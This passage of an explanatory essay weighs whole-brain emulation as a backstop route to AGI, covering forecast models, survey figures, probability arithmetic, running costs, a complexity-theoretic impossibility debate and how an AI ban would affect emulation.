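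Half of the successful runs had produced an emulation by 2064, a quarter by 2053 and three quarters by 2080. But in 20% of all runs, computers never became good enough. Counting those, half of all runs had succeeded by some date between 2064 and 2080. Mandelbaum reports 50% confidence that emulation will arrive by 2064, omitting Sandberg's condition "if it ever arrives".

An earlier version of the model used different data on computing power. Its median date among runs that produced an emulation was slightly sooner, 2059, but 51% of its runs never produced one. A forecast can therefore give an early date for emulation even when the most likely outcome is that it never happens.

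Sandberg warned readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt" because they mostly combined his own guesses. The model also left out the cost of scanning and assumed that scientists could work out how to interpret a scan. Hardware arrived last in 56% of cases. Computing speed is now much less of an obstacle than missing data, so an updated model should probably give more weight to scanning and neuroscience.

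Newer estimates differ by decades. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 neuroscientists in late 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The median forecasts for emulation were about 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

The same neuroscientists gave a median probability of about 40% that someone could in theory create a successful emulation from the structure of a preserved brain. On the similar question of whether a well-preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the experts were split, with answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Only 7 to 12% of the people the researchers contacted took part, and those with a special interest in the subject may have been more likely to reply.

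### From likely steps to a guarantee

Emulation could be likely at every stage and still be uncertain overall. Suppose that machine learning has stalled for good and that these probabilities apply, each on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold:

- 90% that brains can be modelled at a level of detail that computers can handle
- 85% that scans and recordings can capture what such a model needs
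- 85% that researchers work out the rules, including those for learning
- 85% that somebody pays for the whole project
- 90% that no disaster or ban stops it

The probability that all five hold is

*0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50.*

The numbers are only for illustration, but higher ones don't produce a guarantee either. If each step had a probability of 95%, the overall probability would be 77%. For an overall probability of 99%, each step would need about 99.8%.

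Calculations like this can understate the chance that emulation works as a backstop. They make an outcome look less likely the more steps someone lists, and they can leave out other ways of succeeding. They also treat emulation as a single attempt, whereas "eventually" allows many, so if a project runs out of money in one century, people can try again in the next.

A fairer calculation separates facts about biology from human effort. Suppose there is an 80% chance that human emulation is feasible at all and, if it is, a 50% chance in each century that somebody achieves it. The probability of success within *n* centuries is

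*0.8 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ)*,

which is 40% after one century, 70% after three and 79% after six. It never goes above 80%, however long people keep trying. More time can make up for bad luck or a small budget, but not for a brain that can't be copied in practice. The formula also assumes that each new century brings a fresh chance, which a permanent ban or the collapse of civilisation would prevent.

The contribution to AGI is smaller still, because emulation matters only if other methods fail:

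*chance of AGI = chance that other methods work + (chance that they fail × chance that emulation then works).*

If other methods have a 90% chance of producing AGI, and emulation has a 50% chance if they all fail, the total chance is 95%. Emulation halves the chance of never getting AGI, which is a large effect, but a 5% chance remains. The 50% may also be too high, because whatever made all the other methods fail could easily make emulation fail too.

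### What would arrive first

If emulation needs advanced AI, it may not be an independent route to AGI. Relying on PATHFINDER and similar neuron-tracing programs is not a problem, because they already exist and don't have general intelligence. But if working out the learning rules of a human brain requires a machine with the abilities of a human scientist, the backstop argument becomes circular, since AGI would have to exist before emulation could provide it. Nobody knows yet which kind of AI emulation will need.

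Even AGI could not produce an emulation immediately. Lab-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before researchers can use them to study learning rules. The developers would then want to scan and test at least one mouse brain before preserving, slicing and imaging a human brain, which would take several more months. Finishing within a year would be very fast. So if machine learning keeps advancing, AGI will probably come first.

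The cost of running an emulation is another reason for doubt. At $2 an hour for each GPU, the 20,000 GPUs in Schons's estimate would cost $40,000 an hour. A senior professional costs around $200 an hour. Even if the emulation thought five times faster than a person, it would cost $8,000 to do what a person does in an hour, 40 times as much as the professional. Nobody would choose it over a cheaper AI system, and in a world without AGI it would have to compete with the professional. Governments might still pay for a first emulation as a scientific project, and computing may become cheaper, but there is no obvious profit to drive the work.

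Emulation research could also lead to AGI without producing an emulation. Scientists will understand parts of the brain before they can copy all of it. If they discovered how the cortex learns so much from so few examples, AI companies could use the same method in ordinary neural networks. This strengthens the case for inevitability, because even a failed emulation project might provide the idea that AI researchers were missing.

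Some AI safety researchers think this makes emulation research harmful on balance. A full emulation appeals to them because it would start with human values. A partial copy might have much of the ability but few of the values, particularly if modellers fill the gaps in their knowledge by training it to perform well. On this view, dangerous partial copies would be available to AI developers long before a trustworthy full emulation.

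Others share this concern about full emulation projects but defend mapping brains. They argue that a connectome reveals little about how the cortex discovers new things, and could help scientists find the circuits behind compassion and other social instincts, which AI designers might then be able to imitate.

So far, neuroscience has contributed only modestly to AI. The idea of a neural network came from biology, and the design of image-recognition networks drew on studies of vision. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came mainly from mathematics and engineering. But nobody has yet worked out how the cortex learns, so this record isn't a reliable guide to what would happen if somebody did.

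### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also gives an argument for AI that relies on evolution rather than brain scans. Evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent itself. He reasons that human designers should therefore be able to produce intelligence too, so AI will come unless something prevents it.

Anyone who considers the argument from evolution must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Our existence therefore shows that general intelligence is possible, but is weak evidence about how hard that intelligence is to produce. Evolution also had billions of years and enormous numbers of animals to work with. Engineers can work more directly, but the argument doesn't give them a method or an estimate of how long finding one would take.

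### A claimed proof that AGI is intractable

Some researchers argue that AGI is practically impossible. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought may be a kind of computation, but claim to prove that creating human-like AI by machine learning is intractable. This means that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it.

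In this thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has perfect data about what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented. Dr. Ingenia has to produce a program that chooses suitable behaviour meaningfully more often than guessing would. For example, if ten of 1,000 possible behaviours suit a situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time.

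The proof relies on a problem that computer scientists already know to be hard. Someone receives example inputs with yes-or-no answers and must tell which of two cases holds: either a short program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. If Dr. Ingenia's method could always learn, running it on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance would solve this problem. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore conclude that no practical method can do what Dr. Ingenia needs.

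Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof covers the wrong task. It rules out a method that can learn from any data a computer can generate efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Records of chess games, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The same proof would also show that computers can't learn to sort bright pictures from dark ones, which they can easily do.

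To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that it is one of the hard cases. They would also have to account for learning methods' built-in assumptions, which can make a particular task much easier. Guerzhoy doesn't think anyone has proved that AGI is feasible by machine learning, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

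Even a sound version of the proof would not rule out emulation. Dr. Ingenia has to infer a program from behaviour, whereas an emulation project tries to read the mechanism from the brain. The Visual6502 team reconstructed a working processor from photographs of its circuits, without guessing the design from its on-screen output. The proof could be relevant where modellers fit missing parameters to recordings, since that is also a learning problem. But a connectome rules out many wrong answers.

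Van Rooij and colleagues make a stronger argument about the difference between principle and practice. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", which applies to brain emulation as well as to machine learning.

### What AI can already do

Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence that AI systems are becoming generally intelligent. They describe how OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its strong models had repeatedly failed to solve on a popular programming test, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the test's published solutions from memory. Both findings are good reasons to distrust particular scores.

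By December 2026, however, the case for AI progress no longer depends on such tests. AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also proved famous conjectures that experts had been unable to settle for decades, and they can't have memorised those proofs because nobody had written them. People can still disagree about whether this amounts to AGI, but it makes machine learning a much more likely route to AGI than a brain scan, and makes emulation less likely to be needed as a backstop.

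### After a stall or a ban

One such situation is a long stall in machine learning. Emulation's value as a backstop would depend on what caused the stall. If researchers had run out of ideas, the brain would still be a working example to copy, so emulation would be worth trying. If investors had stopped funding the work or chips had become scarce, emulation would be held back too, because it needs a data centre and thousands of microscopes.

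A long international ban on advanced AI would remove emulation's main competitor and might give neuroscientists the decades they need to make emulation work. Some people would prefer to reach AGI through emulation because they would trust a copied human more than an artificial system.

But the ban could easily cover emulation too. A law against software with human-level abilities would include an emulated person. A limit on computing power would probably stop a project that needs 20,000 GPUs. Emulation might escape a law that applied only to training large neural networks, but it would raise its own ethical objections, since early versions might suffer. Governments worried enough about AGI to ban it for decades would have little reason to let anyone build it from a brain scan. A country would have to break the ban, or a later government would have to repeal it, to get AGI this way.
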